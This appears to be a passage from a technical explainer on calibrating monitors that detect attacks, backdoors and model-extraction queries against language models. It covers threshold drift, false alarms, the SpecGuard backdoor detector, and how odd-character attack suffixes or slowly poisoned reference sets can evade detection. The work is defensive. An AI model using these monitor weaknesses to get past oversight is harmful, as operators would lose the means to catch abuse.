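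Calibrating on real prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to 3.2–5.4%, but showed that much of the earlier detection had depended on a threshold that was too loose. On Llama-2, the average share of attacks MTK caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. For one kind of attack, which adds a string of odd characters to a request, MTK caught 11.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. A small error in the threshold can therefore greatly change how many attacks of one kind a monitor catches.

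Harmless changes in wording can also cause false alarms. Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase customers' banking questions without changing what they asked for. Mahalanobis distance flagged all the paraphrases but only 18% of questions on topics outside the service's scope. If customers began using an AI assistant to write their messages, such a monitor might flag nearly all of them.

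Different tasks may need separate thresholds. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors from how often a language model accepts the tokens that a smaller model proposes. On clean inputs, the average acceptance rate ranged from 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for maths problems. Backdoored inputs had much lower average rates in every domain, so the acceptance rate remained useful even where a threshold from another domain did not work.

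Normal use also changes over time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studied monitors for coordinated attempts to copy a model by querying it. Thresholds set on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later normal weeks, against a target of 1%. The paper recommends calibrating on whole past weeks and comparing each with a reference from an earlier period. Mixing individual accounts from different weeks doesn't work, because it removes the clusters and trends found in real traffic.

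The easiest way to update a depth monitor is to replace its calibration set, which changes the threshold but not the scores. This is enough if the false-alarm rate has drifted but depth still separates anomalies from normal inputs. If the service now receives a new kind of normal request, the operator also has to add examples of it to the reference set. This changes every depth score, so the operator then has to recalibrate the threshold.

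Changing the reference set can affect detection in unexpected ways. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts in MTK's reference set with examples resembling the odd-character attack. On Llama-3, the share of these attacks caught rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the odd-character attack got worse, and the average for the other kinds fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A depth monitor may react differently because it stores only normal inputs. An operator can check by rescoring a saved collection of known anomalies after every update.

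Updating the reference set too quickly is also risky. If last week's traffic always becomes this week's reference set, a slow change never looks unusual, and abusive inputs can enter the set before anyone notices them. Waiting a few weeks before adding new data gives the operator time to review it. Also running the batch test against an older, fixed set would show how much normal use has changed since the operator last examined it.
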